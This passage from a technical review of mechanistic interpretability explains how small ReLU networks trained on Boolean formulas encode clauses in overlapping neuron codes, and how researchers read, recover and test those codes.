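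Training on the all-pairs task can lead to a different solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with 100 inputs, three of them on, and usually 1,000 hidden neurons. The learned weights were dense. Each neuron had only two weight values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, so every neuron contributed to every output. The networks did not switch to one neuron per pair even when they had enough neurons to do so. Newgas's approximate analysis finds that the variance of the error falls as 1/n in the dense solution and roughly as 1/√n in the sparse one. The dense solution is therefore more accurate when few inputs are on and the layer is wide. A trained network may still compute every AND even if it lacks the hand-built codes.

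### Readout from random weights

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already supports a readout for every AND, before any training. Their theorem uses normally distributed weights and biases of zero. The idea is easier to see with weights of +1 and −1. For any two inputs there are four kinds of neurons, and random signs make all four about equally common:

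| Weights on x1 and x2 | Output if only x1 is on | Output if only x2 is on | Output if both are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compute the AND of x1 and x2, the readout adds the outputs of the neurons whose two signs match and subtracts those of the neurons whose signs differ. The result is 0 if only one of the two inputs is on and 2 if both are, so half of it is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over n neurons reduces the error to the order of 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dense solution that Newgas found has a readout with the same pattern of signs.

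This result weakens the evidence from *probes*, the readouts that researchers commonly fit to a network's activity to test whether it contains some piece of information. Even if a probe can read (x1 AND x2), the network may not use that AND, because random weights would have made it readable too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. They also advise caution about how many of the features that sparse autoencoders find play a part in a model's computation.

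The same argument applies to a network with a single True/False output. The readout for each clause is a list of weights, one per neuron. Adding the lists for all the clauses gives a single list, which computes the number of true clauses. If the first layer is wide enough, its weights can therefore stay random while only the output weights adapt to the formula. In some of Newgas's runs with ten or more active inputs, mostly in narrow layers, the first-layer weights similarly stayed at their initial values, and the network relied entirely on the readout. These networks performed poorly, but they show that training can leave the first layer without any learned structure.

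Structured weights therefore need the random-weight control from the previous section before they count as evidence of learning. In a layer with 16 neurons and random signs, any two inputs have matching signs on about eight neurons and are both positive on about four. A researcher who looked only at x3 and x11 could call those four neurons a code, whether or not the formula contains (x3 AND x11). The eight-pair formula leaves 112 other pairs of variables for comparison. If the inputs of a clause have matching signs on many more neurons than those pairs do, and the network's output weights use the matching neurons, chance is no longer a good explanation.

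Interference close to the theoretical minimum is not good evidence that training finds efficient arrangements, though some researchers had taken it as a sign of this, because random arrangements come close too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examines the interference that arises when a linear readout recovers F features from d < F dimensions. Its mean square cannot fall below (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). For three features in two dimensions the minimum is 1/4, which three directions at angles of 120 degrees achieve. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05 percent of the minimum. All 40 published matrices they tested, most of them from sparse autoencoders, were further from it than random matrices of the same shape, by up to 20 percent. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized model came within 0.7 percent of the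 minimum, so in this case the learned structure appeared as a departure from the minimum.

For networks trained on formulas, a direct test is to freeze the first layer at its random starting values and train only the output weights. If this network is as accurate as the fully trained one, accuracy is not evidence that the first layer of the trained network has learned the clauses.

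## Reading the hidden layer of a trained network

Training on a formula can produce codes much like the hand-built ones. Adler and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. They trained it with the pairs recipe on a randomly chosen formula:

(x3 AND x11) OR (x9 AND x13) OR (x2 AND x6) OR (x0 AND x4) OR (x5 AND x12) OR (x7 AND x15) OR (x8 AND x10) OR (x1 AND x14)

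The variables and the neurons are each numbered from 0 to 15. Training consisted of 2,000 passes over the 30,000 examples. Each hidden neuron had a bias but the output unit had none, which affects how the network rejects false inputs. Adler and colleagues describe the outcome as typical for formulas of this kind.

### From weights to codes

In its raw form, W1 is a grid of 256 positive and negative numbers with no visible order, except that neuron 2 hardly takes part in the computation. Four steps bring out the structure:

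1. Reorder the columns of W1 so that the two variables of each clause, here called *partners*, are next to each other. Column 3 goes next to column 11, column 9 next to column 13, and so on. In many rows the partners now have the same value, but not in all.
2. Keep only the rows of the positive witnesses, the neurons with a positive output weight. In these rows, the partners' weights are almost identical throughout.
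3. For each clause, list the neurons on which both partners have positive weights. This list is the clause's code.
4. Check the biases of those neurons. In this network, every positive witness has a clearly negative bias.

The last step is necessary because a neuron with two positive weights and no negative bias would respond to either variable alone, as an OR does.

Adler and colleagues give the codes of three clauses:

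| Clause | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x3 AND x11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x9 AND x13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x5 AND x12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

The codes differ in length, and they overlap. Neuron 6 is in all three, and the first and third codes share three neurons. Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four clauses: (x3 AND x11), (x0 AND x4), (x7 AND x15) and (x1 AND x14).

The match between partners is unlikely to be due to chance. The three codes include nine different neurons, so the network has at least nine positive witnesses. If the signs were set by fair coin flips, two given columns would agree on all nine with probability 1/512. In the trained network, the partners agree in all eight pairs.

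### Tracing a true and a false input

The variables x3 and x11 both have positive weights on all six neurons of their code. When both variables are on, their combined weights exceed the threshold on each of these neurons, so six positive witnesses are on and the network outputs True.

When x3 and x4 are on instead, no clause is true, because the partner of x3 is x11 and the partner of x4 is x0. But x3 and x4 both have positive weights on neurons 0 and 4. Neuron 4 has a similar output for this input and the previous one, so its value alone does not distinguish them. The two codes differ in their number of active neurons, which is two for this input and six for the previous one.

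In this network, even two are enough to cause an error. A positive witness never contributes less than zero, and the output unit has no bias, so the total can fall below zero only if a negative witness is on. The hand-built networks used a negative output bias to offset such stray signals, but in this network the negative witnesses have to offset them.

Neuron 3 pushes the network strongly toward False when x3 and x4 are both true. Its weights on both variables are positive, so its output is large, and that output is then multiplied by a negative weight. Its weights on x3 and x11 have opposite signs, so they largely cancel when the clause (x3 AND x11) is true.

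This example uses round numbers instead of the learned values to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The neurons in the codes have weights of 1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 1. Neuron 3 has weights of 1 on x3 and x4, weights of −1 on their partners x11 and x0, no bias, and an output weight of −2.

| Inputs that are on | From positive witnesses | Output of neuron 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
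| x3, x11 | 6 | 0 | 6 | True |
| x3, x4 | 2 | 2 | −2 | False |
| x3, x0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | True (wrong) |

The last row shows why one negative witness is not enough. Neuron 3 has opposite signs on x4 and x0, so it misses the false pair (x3, x0), and another negative witness with positive weights on x3 and x0 must detect it. If every negative witness had opposite signs on the partners of every clause, the network would need at least six of them to detect all 112 false pairs. The trained network can have at most six, since nine or more neurons are positive witnesses and neuron 2 is nearly idle.

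Adler and colleagues describe the negative witnesses as essentially computing an XOR of the two partners. Strictly, a single neuron computes half of one. ReLU(x3 − x11) is 1 when x3 is on without x11, and 0 otherwise. A neuron with the signs reversed covers the other case, and together they give the full XOR:

ReLU(x3 − x11) + ReLU(x11 − x3) = x3 XOR x11

A variable that is on without its partner is evidence for False because it cannot make its clause true, but another clause can still make the formula true. If x3, x9 and x13 are on, x3 has no partner, so the positive signal from the code for (x9 AND x13) has to outweigh the negative signal from x3.

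Negative witnesses are necessary in this network because it has no output bias, but they also form in networks that have one. In larger experiments with an output bias, Adler and colleagues found that about half the hidden neurons were negative witnesses. They note that the importance of these neurons seems to depend on the task.

### Recovering the formula from the weights

The reading procedure starts from the formula, so it can confirm a known answer but cannot find an unknown one. Adler and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the formula from W1 alone:

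1. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
2. Compute the correlation between each column and every other column.
3. Pair each column with the one it correlates with most strongly.

The absolute values matter because partners have equal weights on the positive witnesses but opposite ones on many negative witnesses. The following invented example has three positive witnesses and two negative ones:

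| | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| x11 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.7 |

The correlation between these two rows is almost exactly zero, because the agreement on the first three neurons offsets the disagreement on the last two. The correlation between their absolute values is 1.

This method uses the sizes of the weights and discards their signs, whereas the reading procedure relies mainly on the signs. If every weight were 1 or −1, the signs could still show the codes, but the absolute values would all be equal, leaving no variation to correlate.

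Adler and colleagues tested the method on hidden layers and training sets of several sizes, with the size of the formulas matched to the hidden layer. For each setting, they trained networks on ten random formulas, measured the error on new inputs, and counted how many pairs the method identified correctly. With enough training data, it almost always recovered the whole formula. Recovery required about as much data as the network needed to generalize, and it was nearly perfect where the test error was small. For comparison, a random guess at the partner of one of 16 variables is right one time in 15.

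This result counts against the possibility, raised in the previous section, that an accurate network has a random first layer and relies entirely on its output weights. Such a network would have a low test error but no recoverable pairs. But the method ignores W2, so it cannot show that the output depends on the recovered pairs.

The experiment is useful as a test of whether the weights contain the formula, but it is not a practical way to discover formulas. About 3,000 of the 30,000 training examples in the pairs recipe are True with only two variables on, and each of those reveals a clause directly.

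The method works because each variable has exactly one partner. In a clause of four variables, each variable has three partners, so the researcher would have to work out which columns belong in each group. The method can also fail when clauses share a variable. For example, the neuron ReLU(2x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) computes (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3). If several neurons had weights in these proportions, the columns for x2 and x3 would be identical, and the method would pair x2 with x3, even though x2 AND x3 is not a clause.

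Even for separate pairs, the method identifies only which variables are paired. The researcher must already know that the connective is AND, or infer it from the signs and biases. The method also assigns a partner to every variable, including any that the formula does not contain. The matches need not be mutual, since x3 may correlate best with x11 while x11 correlates best with another column. In a read-once formula, such a mismatch at least reveals an error. Once an earlier layer has mixed the variables, the columns no longer correspond to single variables, and the method does not apply without further work.

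### Why neurons serve several clauses when there is room

The network could compute the eight clauses without sharing neurons between them, using only nine of its sixteen neurons. Eight would each compute one AND exactly, with an output weight of 1. The ninth, with no input weights, a bias of 1 and an output weight of −0.5, would replace the missing output bias. The total would then be −0.5 for every False input and at least 0.5 for every True one.

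Training did not produce this solution. Neuron 4 alone is used to compute four clauses, so the network is polysemantic. A shortage of neurons cannot explain this, because the network computes fewer features than it has neurons.

Adler and colleagues suggest that the reason is combinatorial. Many more arrangements compute the formula with overlapping codes than with separate ones, so probably many more local minima (sets of weights that no small change improves) have overlapping codes. Gradient descent is then more likely to reach an overlapping solution and stay there. They offer this as a conjecture and say that more evidence or a proof would be interesting.

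By a rough count, the difference could be large. If no neuron serves more than one clause, each of the 16 neurons can serve one of the eight clauses or none, so there are at most 9^16 arrangements, or about 2 × 10^15. If each clause instead uses any four of the 16 neurons, there are 1,820 possible codes per clause and 1,820^8 arrangements, or about 10^26. Some clauses share neurons in every one of these arrangements, because eight separate codes of four neurons would need 32 neurons. Even if only one in a million of them worked, the working ones would outnumber the arrangements without sharing by more than 10,000 to one.

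But training does not amount to a random draw from the possible arrangements, so a count of codes does not measure how often training from a random starting point leads to a given kind of solution. That frequency matters more than the number of such solutions.

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, propose that polysemanticity can arise from a network's initial weights. Even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, the random starting weights can favor the same neuron for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. They call the result *incidental* polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, either noise or pressure toward sparse activity can preserve the overlap. The work establishes this mechanism in simplified settings and reports it in trained models.

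Such coincidences are common even when there are twice as many neurons as features. If eight clauses each started on a randomly chosen neuron out of 16, at least two would share a neuron 88 percent of the time.

The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If the starting weights determine which clauses share a neuron, a researcher should be able to predict much of the final overlap from those weights. The counting argument implies only that overlap will be common.

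It is also unclear how far the incidental mechanism applies to formulas. In the basic model of Lecomte and colleagues, no input contains two features at once, so features that share a neuron seldom interfere with each other. In the pairs recipe, two to six variables are on in every input, and shared neurons regularly produce false signals. Overlap that began by chance would have to survive training despite this interference. Longer codes and negative witnesses both reduce the interference, which may be why the overlap survives.

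The experiments by Bronstein and colleagues pose a problem for the counting argument. Their networks aligned with the clauses even though many other solutions fitted the data, so the abundance of those solutions evidently did not determine which one the networks learned.

Their setting differs from the pairs recipe in two ways, either of which could explain the contrast. Their networks are convex, so they have no negative witnesses to cancel the false signals from shared neurons. Their inputs are also uniform, with half the variables on, which makes it harder for clauses to share neurons. A neuron with weights of 1 on the eight variables of four clauses, and a bias of −1, would be on for 96 percent of uniform inputs, but for only about 65 percent of inputs with two to six random variables on. Training a convex network on sparse inputs, and an ordinary one on uniform inputs, would help separate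 the two explanations.

The cause of the overlap in the 16-neuron network is still unknown. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic responses alone are not enough to identify it.

### Testing single neurons as logic gates

In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in ordinary ReLU networks do not behave like logic gates, even though the networks compute logical formulas.

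Li and colleagues trained the networks on the complete truth tables of randomly generated formulas. Depending on their size, the networks reproduced between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the truth tables without error. Li and colleagues then computed the output of every hidden neuron on every possible input. A gate has only two output values, so a neuron passed the test if its output, rounded to six decimal places, took no more than two values.

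Only about 10 percent of the neurons in the first hidden layer passed, and the average across all hidden layers was about 20 percent. Allowing deviations of up to 0.001 hardly changed these figures. Li and colleagues propose an alternative architecture in which every unit is a gate by design. It reproduced 97.1 percent of the truth tables, slightly fewer than the ordinary networks did. Li and colleagues conclude that the low pass rates cast doubt on the ordinary networks' reasoning abilities.

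The pass rates do show that a researcher cannot translate such a network into a circuit one neuron at a time. They are weaker evidence about whether it computes the formula, because the test rejects many neurons that contribute to a correct logical computation:

| Neuron | Possible outputs | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), exact AND | 0, 1 | Yes |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.4), soft AND | 0, 0.6 | Yes |
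| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.6), soft AND | 0, 0.4, 1.4 | No |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1), in the codes of two clauses | 0, 1, 2, 3 | No |

The two soft ANDs differ only in their thresholds, and the next layer can use either. The last neuron fails because it is polysemantic. In a hand-built network that provably computes every clause, any neuron shared by the codes of two clauses would fail for the same reason. A neuron that never turns on also passes, because it has only one value, so the 10 percent may include neurons that compute nothing.

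Li and colleagues also ran a more lenient test. They turned each neuron's output into a true or false value and looked for a simple function with the same truth table. For the first layer, the candidates were single variables, their negations and the 16 possible two-input gates. Between 46 and 48 percent of first-layer neurons matched one of these exactly, and on average a neuron agreed with its best match on about 94 percent of inputs. However, the constant TRUE gate, which ignores its inputs, dominated the exact matches across all layers. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating a high match score as evidence of widespread logic.

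Their conversion rule could account for much of this. It counts a neuron as true whenever its output is at least as high as when all the inputs are off. The exact AND, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), outputs 0 when all the inputs are off, and a ReLU never outputs less than 0, so the rule classifies a perfect AND neuron as the constant TRUE. It would do the same to every positive witness in the 16-neuron network, because they all have negative biases. A threshold halfway between the neuron's outputs for true and false clauses would identify the AND correctly, but choosing it requires some idea of what the neuron computes.

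In later work, two of the same researchers, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, require each group of neurons that computes a gate to have a meaning, but no longer require this of each neuron. For example, they compute the OR of r inputs with sum s as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). This pair of neurons computes OR without error, but the first neuron can have any whole-number value from 0 to r, so it would fail the two-value test whenever r is at least 2.

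A code is also a group of neurons, so a researcher could test it in the same exhaustive way. For (x3 AND x11), the researcher would add up the outputs of its six neurons on each of the 65,536 inputs and check whether one threshold separates the inputs that make the clause true from the rest.

The code might well fail to identify which clauses are true. With weights of 1 on the neurons in each code, 0 elsewhere and biases of −1, the outputs of the six neurons sum to 6 when only x3 and x11 are on. They also sum to 6 when x5, x12, x9 and x13 are on, because neuron 6 then outputs 3 and neurons 0, 10 and 15 output 1 each. The network's answer would still be right in that case, since two other clauses are true. The learned weights outside the codes are not exactly zero, and negative ones would reduce the false signal, so the real network may do better than this simplified one.

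## Other tasks: negation, OR, patterns in a string and several outputs

The trained networks so far computed ORs of plain ANDs and had a single True/False output. Adler and colleagues also trained networks on other tasks and again looked for neurons on which related inputs have a characteristic pattern of signs, which depends on the task. The evidence here comes mainly from their paper, because the later studies by Kodama and colleagues and by Bebchuk and Shavit use only formulas without negations.

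### Negated variables

A neuron can compute an AND that includes a negated variable if that variable has a negative weight. NOT x4 equals 1 − x4, so the exact neuron for (x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND NOT x4) is

ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + (1 − x4) − 3) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − x4 − 2)

The threshold here is 2, down from 3 for a plain clause of four variables. Each neuron in the code has three positive weights and one negative (3P1N), instead of the four positive weights (4P) used for the plain clause.

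Adler and colleagues trained a network on two clauses, each with three plain variables and one negated variable. They found 3P1N codes, with the negative weight on the negated variable. The position of the negative weight strengthens the evidence, because if coin flips decided the signs, a neuron would have exactly one negative weight in a clause one time in four, but would match this exact pattern only one time in sixteen.

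Tracing two inputs through the network gave an output of 0.9999, where 1 means True, for the input that satisfied a clause and 0.0015 for the one that broke it. In an example of the mechanism with round numbers, the code has four neurons, each with weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1.5. The output weights are 1 and the output bias is −4.

| Inputs that are on | Weighted sum | Output of each neuron | Total | Answer |
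|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | True |
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | False |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | False |

Switching on x4 lowers the total as much as switching off x3 does. In a formula without negations, switching on a variable can never change the output from True to False.

Whether a network learns the negative weight depends on the training examples. Suppose an input has five of 32 variables on, including x1, x2 and x3. If the other two are chosen at random, x4 is one of them only 7 percent of the time. A network that gave x4 no weight would still evaluate the clause correctly on 93 percent of the inputs that have the three plain variables on. To penalize that shortcut, the researcher has to include near misses in which only the negated variable makes the clause false.

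Negation also changes the patterns to expect on negative witnesses, the neurons that count as evidence for False. For plain clauses of four, Bebchuk and Shavit describe their typical pattern as 3N1P, with one positive weight and three negative. Such a neuron responds when one variable is on without the others. Replacing x4 with NOT x4 reverses the fourth sign:

| Signs for the plain clause | Signs with x4 negated | New pattern |
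|---|---|---|
| + − − − | + − − + | 2P2N |
| − + − − | − + − + | 2P2N |
| − − + − | − − + + | 2P2N |
| − − − + | − − − − | 4N |

Training may not necessarily produce all four. With a suitable bias, the 4N neuron responds when all four variables are off, as they are in many sparse inputs. An output bias could have much the same effect.

The same pattern can therefore mean different things in different networks. Bebchuk and Shavit also find 3P1N, 2P2N and 4N in networks trained on plain clauses, but treat them there as additional structure rather than the main evidence for or against a clause. A researcher who did not know the formula could not tell from a single 3P1N neuron whether the clause contained a negation.

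Negation can also prevent two clauses from sharing any neurons. If x4 is negated in one clause and plain in the other, a neuron in both codes would need a weight on x4 that was both negative and positive.

### Telling OR from AND

The signs of the weights do not distinguish OR from AND. ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes x1 AND x2, while ReLU(x1 + x2) is positive whenever at least one of the two variables is on. The two neurons have the same positive weights and differ only in their biases.

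Adler and colleagues found this difference in trained networks, where the mean first-layer bias was 0.0079 for OR and −0.61 for AND. With weights of 1, a bias of −0.61 gives nearly the same soft AND as the earlier example with b = 0.6.

However, the size of a bias means little on its own. Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the network's answers unchanged, so a researcher should compare each neuron's bias with its weights. The mean bias could also be near zero because large positive and negative biases cancel, so the individual values are more informative.

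### An AND of ORs

A formula in *conjunctive normal form*, or CNF, reverses the two levels of a DNF formula. It is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR, for example

(x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4)

Adler and colleagues found that the network learned the AND of two ORs as the negation of an OR of ANDs, with every variable negated. It did not use the more obvious method, in which the hidden neurons compute the two ORs and the output unit computes their AND.

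The two forms are equivalent by De Morgan's rules: NOT (A AND B) equals (NOT A) OR (NOT B), and NOT (A OR B) equals (NOT A) AND (NOT B). For the example, the derivation takes three steps:

1. The formula is false when at least one of its clauses is false, so its negation is NOT (x1 OR x2) OR NOT (x3 OR x4).
2. An OR is false only when both of its variables are off, so the negation becomes (NOT x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x3 AND NOT x4).
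3. Negating this once more restores the original formula: NOT [(NOT x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x3 AND NOT x4)].

The expression inside the square brackets is a DNF formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the complement of a CNF formula with k variables per clause is a DNF formula with k variables per clause. A method for learning DNF formulas can therefore also learn CNF formulas if the labels are flipped. The complement has the same number of clauses as the original formula, whereas multiplying out the original clauses would produce far more.

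Comparing two small networks shows why the negated form suits a single hidden layer. One network has an OR neuron for each clause, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x3 + x4). The other has a neuron for each clause that detects when both variables are off, ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and ReLU(1 − x3 − x4).

| Inputs that are on | Formula | Sum of the OR neurons | Sum of the "both off" neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | False | 0 | 2 |
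| x1 | False | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | False | 2 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | True | 2 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | True | 3 | 0 |
| all four | True | 4 | 0 |

The OR neurons fail because one clause with two variables on contributes as much as two clauses with one variable on in each. The "both off" neurons give the right answer with output weights of −1 and an output bias of 0.5. They are negative witnesses, with negative input weights and a positive bias. They stay just as simple for longer clauses. For example, ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3 − x4) is positive only when all four variables are off.

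A network can still use the ORs directly if it computes each one with the pair of neurons described in the previous section, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), whose output never exceeds 1. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) uses such pairs in a hand-built network for CNF formulas. The network counts the satisfied clauses and subtracts one less than the total number of clauses, so the result is positive only when all are satisfied. The negated form is simpler because it needs only one neuron per clause, but this does not prove that training finds it because it is simpler.

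The formula a researcher writes down is therefore not always the one to look for in the weights. In the exact solution above, the clauses appear as negative weights on negative witnesses, whereas someone who expected ORs would search for positive weights on positive witnesses.

The two forms may not be entirely different computations. The exact neuron for (NOT x1 AND NOT x2) outputs 1 when the OR is false and 0 when it is true, so it also represents x1 OR x2 with the two values swapped. Méloux and colleagues ignore such swaps when they count the logical explanations of a network, and by that standard the choice between the two forms is partly one of naming. The choice still matters in practice because silencing a "both off" neuron removes evidence for False, whereas silencing an OR neuron with a positive output weight removes evidence for True.

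A CNF task also needs different inputs. With eight separate pairs, the formula is true only if at least eight of the 16 variables are on, so the pairs recipe, which turns on two to six variables, would produce no True examples. Under uniform sampling, the CNF formula would be true only 10 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the DNF.

### Runs of four in a string

In a further task, the order of the variables matters. The network receives a string of 128 bits, has 128 hidden neurons, and has to report whether the string contains a run of four, meaning four neighboring bits that are all on. This is also an OR of ANDs:

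(x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4) OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4 AND x5) OR (x3 AND x4 AND x5 AND x6) OR …

A run can start at 125 places, so there are 125 clauses, and most variables occur in four of them. Every isolated run also creates two near misses, which are possible runs with three of their four bits on. For example, if x5 to x8 are on and their neighbors are off, the near misses start at x4 and x6.

Adler and colleagues found codes for the positions that average 12.77 neurons each, with an average overlap of 2.35 neurons. These codes are longer than chance would produce. If coin flips decided the signs of the weights, about 8 of the 128 neurons would have positive weights on any given four bits, or about 4 if only half the neurons were positive witnesses.

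The average neuron belongs to about 12 codes, although the network has enough neurons for each of the 125 clauses to have its own. As in the network for eight pairs, the sharing therefore cannot be explained by a shortage of neurons.

The yes/no label does not even require the network to separate all the positions. The single neuron

ReLU(x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + 2x4 + x5 − 6)

is positive exactly when a run starts at x1 or x2. The three middle bits contribute 6 if they are all on, and at least one end bit must then push the sum above the threshold. If a middle bit is off, the sum cannot exceed 6. With neurons like this one, 63 would be enough to detect a run at any of the 125 places. Each would belong to the codes of two positions, so the two codes would be identical and could not show which of the two runs was present.

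To test whether the trained network separates the positions, Adler and colleagues built a decoder from the codes alone. It identified the exact set of runs for 82.63 percent of inputs.

A simplified example shows how codes can reveal a position. Each code has 13 neurons, with weights of 1 on its four bits and biases of −2.5. Neighboring codes share two neurons. Only bits x5 to x8 are on.

| Possible run | Bits on | Average output over its code |
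|---|---|---|
| x4 to x7 | 3 | 0.65 |
| x5 to x8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| x6 to x9 | 3 | 0.65 |

Without shared neurons, the two false runs would average 0.5. The overlap raises the average to 0.65, but a threshold of 1 still separates them from the true run. Other active bits would add noise.

An answer counts as correct only if the whole set is right. If errors at the 125 positions were independent, a score of 82.63 percent would require each decision to be right about 99.85 percent of the time. The score should also be compared with a baseline, because a decoder that always reported "no runs" would be exactly right on every False input. Inputs that do contain runs are therefore a better test of whether the codes locate them.

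On the yes/no question, the network's two error rates were 0.71 and 1.65 percent, against about 7 percent for the decoder. The codes alone therefore reproduce most of the right answers, but not all. The network can also use the exact sizes of the weights and the signals from negative witnesses, which a list of code neurons leaves out.

The decoder's threshold also includes a factor of 1.9 that Adler and colleagues set by hand. This one number cannot store which neurons belong to which of 125 positions, but setting it by hand means that the theory alone did not predict how strong a signal must be to count as a run. If the researchers chose the factor using the same inputs they used for the score, the score is somewhat optimistic.

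### Whether the network uses the positions

The label doesn't specify where a run is, yet the decoder can usually recover its position. This suggests that a network trained on a coarse question can develop finer features that help to answer it. But the answer may not depend on every feature the decoder can recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that a network's activity can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never use.

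The decoder avoids one weakness of an ordinary probe, because nobody trained it to find runs. But this is not enough to show that the network learned to detect them. In the theorem by Hänni and colleagues on random layers, the readout also comes directly from the signs of the weights, and it recovers the AND of any two inputs from a wide, untrained layer.

A rough calculation suggests that random weights would not explain the result for runs of four. In a layer of 128 neurons with random weights of 1 and −1 and no biases, about eight neurons have positive weights on all four bits of a given run. The run contributes 4 to each of these neurons when it is complete and 3 when one bit is missing. If ten other bits are on, their random contributions typically shift the average over the eight neurons by about 1. This noise is as large as the difference between a complete run and a near miss, so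 a decoder that only averaged the code neurons would often confuse a run with its neighbors. A more sophisticated decoder might do better. The direct control is to apply the same decoder to an untrained network, and then to one with a random first layer and trained output weights.

Neither control would show whether the trained network uses the codes. Shi and colleagues argue that this requires evidence about the network's later behavior. For example, a researcher could silence the neurons in one position's code and check whether the network misses runs there more often than elsewhere. Since the average neuron is in the codes of about 12 positions, this would inevitably affect how well the network detects some other runs too. In a good test, the researcher would therefore use the overlaps between codes to predict which other positions would be affected, and by how much.

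### Several formulas with one hidden layer

Adler and colleagues also trained networks to evaluate several formulas at once, with one output per formula and a shared hidden layer. Each hidden neuron then has several output weights, so it can be a positive witness for one formula and a negative witness for another.

Accuracy was 97.30 percent with two formulas and 95.05 percent with three. With four, it fell to about two thirds, compared with one half for random guessing on a balanced yes/no question. The sudden drop suggests that the hidden layer had reached a limit on how much it could compute.

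The neurons specialized by output, which makes sense because sharing a neuron between formulas is riskier than sharing one within a formula. In the hand-built network with three clauses, a shared neuron caused a false alarm for (x7 AND x9) when x2, x4 and x7 were on. The error was harmless because (x2 AND x4) already made the formula true. If the two clauses had belonged to different formulas, the output for the formula containing (x7 AND x9) would have been wrong.

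The networks with several outputs also used far fewer negative witnesses. Specialization may leave fewer neurons for each formula, and negative witnesses are easier to do without because an output bias can partly replace them, whereas positive witnesses are necessary to detect the clauses. Another possible reason is that a neuron can now raise one output and lower another, which makes the distinction between positive and negative witnesses less clear than in a network with one output. Comparing networks with the same number of neurons per formula would help separate these explanations.

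Extra outputs can also reduce ambiguity about what a network computes, because the weights have to fit more labels at once. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons on one to six logic gates in parallel. The number of valid explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, then did not change significantly. When they instead widened the hidden layers of single-gate networks from two neurons to five, the median number of logical readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

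## Expressing first-layer weights in the feature basis

In all the networks so far, each column of W1 belonged to one variable, so a researcher could compare the columns for x3 and x11 directly. Language models first turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the later layers receive only those numbers. To imitate this in a small network, researchers place an *embedding matrix* C0, with one column per variable, in front of the hidden layer, which then receives C0x instead of x. Each column of W1 then belongs to one coordinate of the embedding, and each coordinate can mix many variables.

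### Undoing a known embedding

The hidden layer now computes ReLU(W1(C0x) + b1). Since W1(C0x) equals (W1C0)x, this layer is equivalent to one that takes x directly and has weights W1C0. Each column of W1C0 corresponds to one variable again, so this product expresses the first-layer weights in the *feature basis*, the coordinate system in which each axis is one feature.

Suppose there are four variables and C0 is half the 4 by 4 Hadamard matrix, a grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another:

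| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Coordinate 2 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| Coordinate 3 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Coordinate 4 | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

A neuron with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) on the four variables has the row (0, 0, 2, 0) in W1, because coordinate 3 is already half of x1 + x2 − x3 − x4. Someone who mistook the columns for variables would conclude that the neuron responds to x3 alone. Multiplying the row by C0 recovers the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), which show the pair x1 and x2.

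The same embedding would disguise the three-neuron network from the first section, which computes (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4):

| Neuron | Weights on x1 to x4 | Row of W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computes x1 AND x2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| 2, computes x3 AND x4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| 3, shared by both clauses | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

The network gives the same answers as before with these rows and the embedding. But the raw row of neuron 1 looks like x1 AND x3, which is not a clause, and the second and fourth columns are all zeros, as if the network ignored x2 and x4.

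The calculation is exact only because nothing nonlinear lies between C0 and W1. If the embedding passed through a ReLU first, the ReLU would raise coordinate 3 from −½ to 0 for an input with only x3 on. The neuron with the row (0, 0, 2, 0) would then receive 0 instead of −1.

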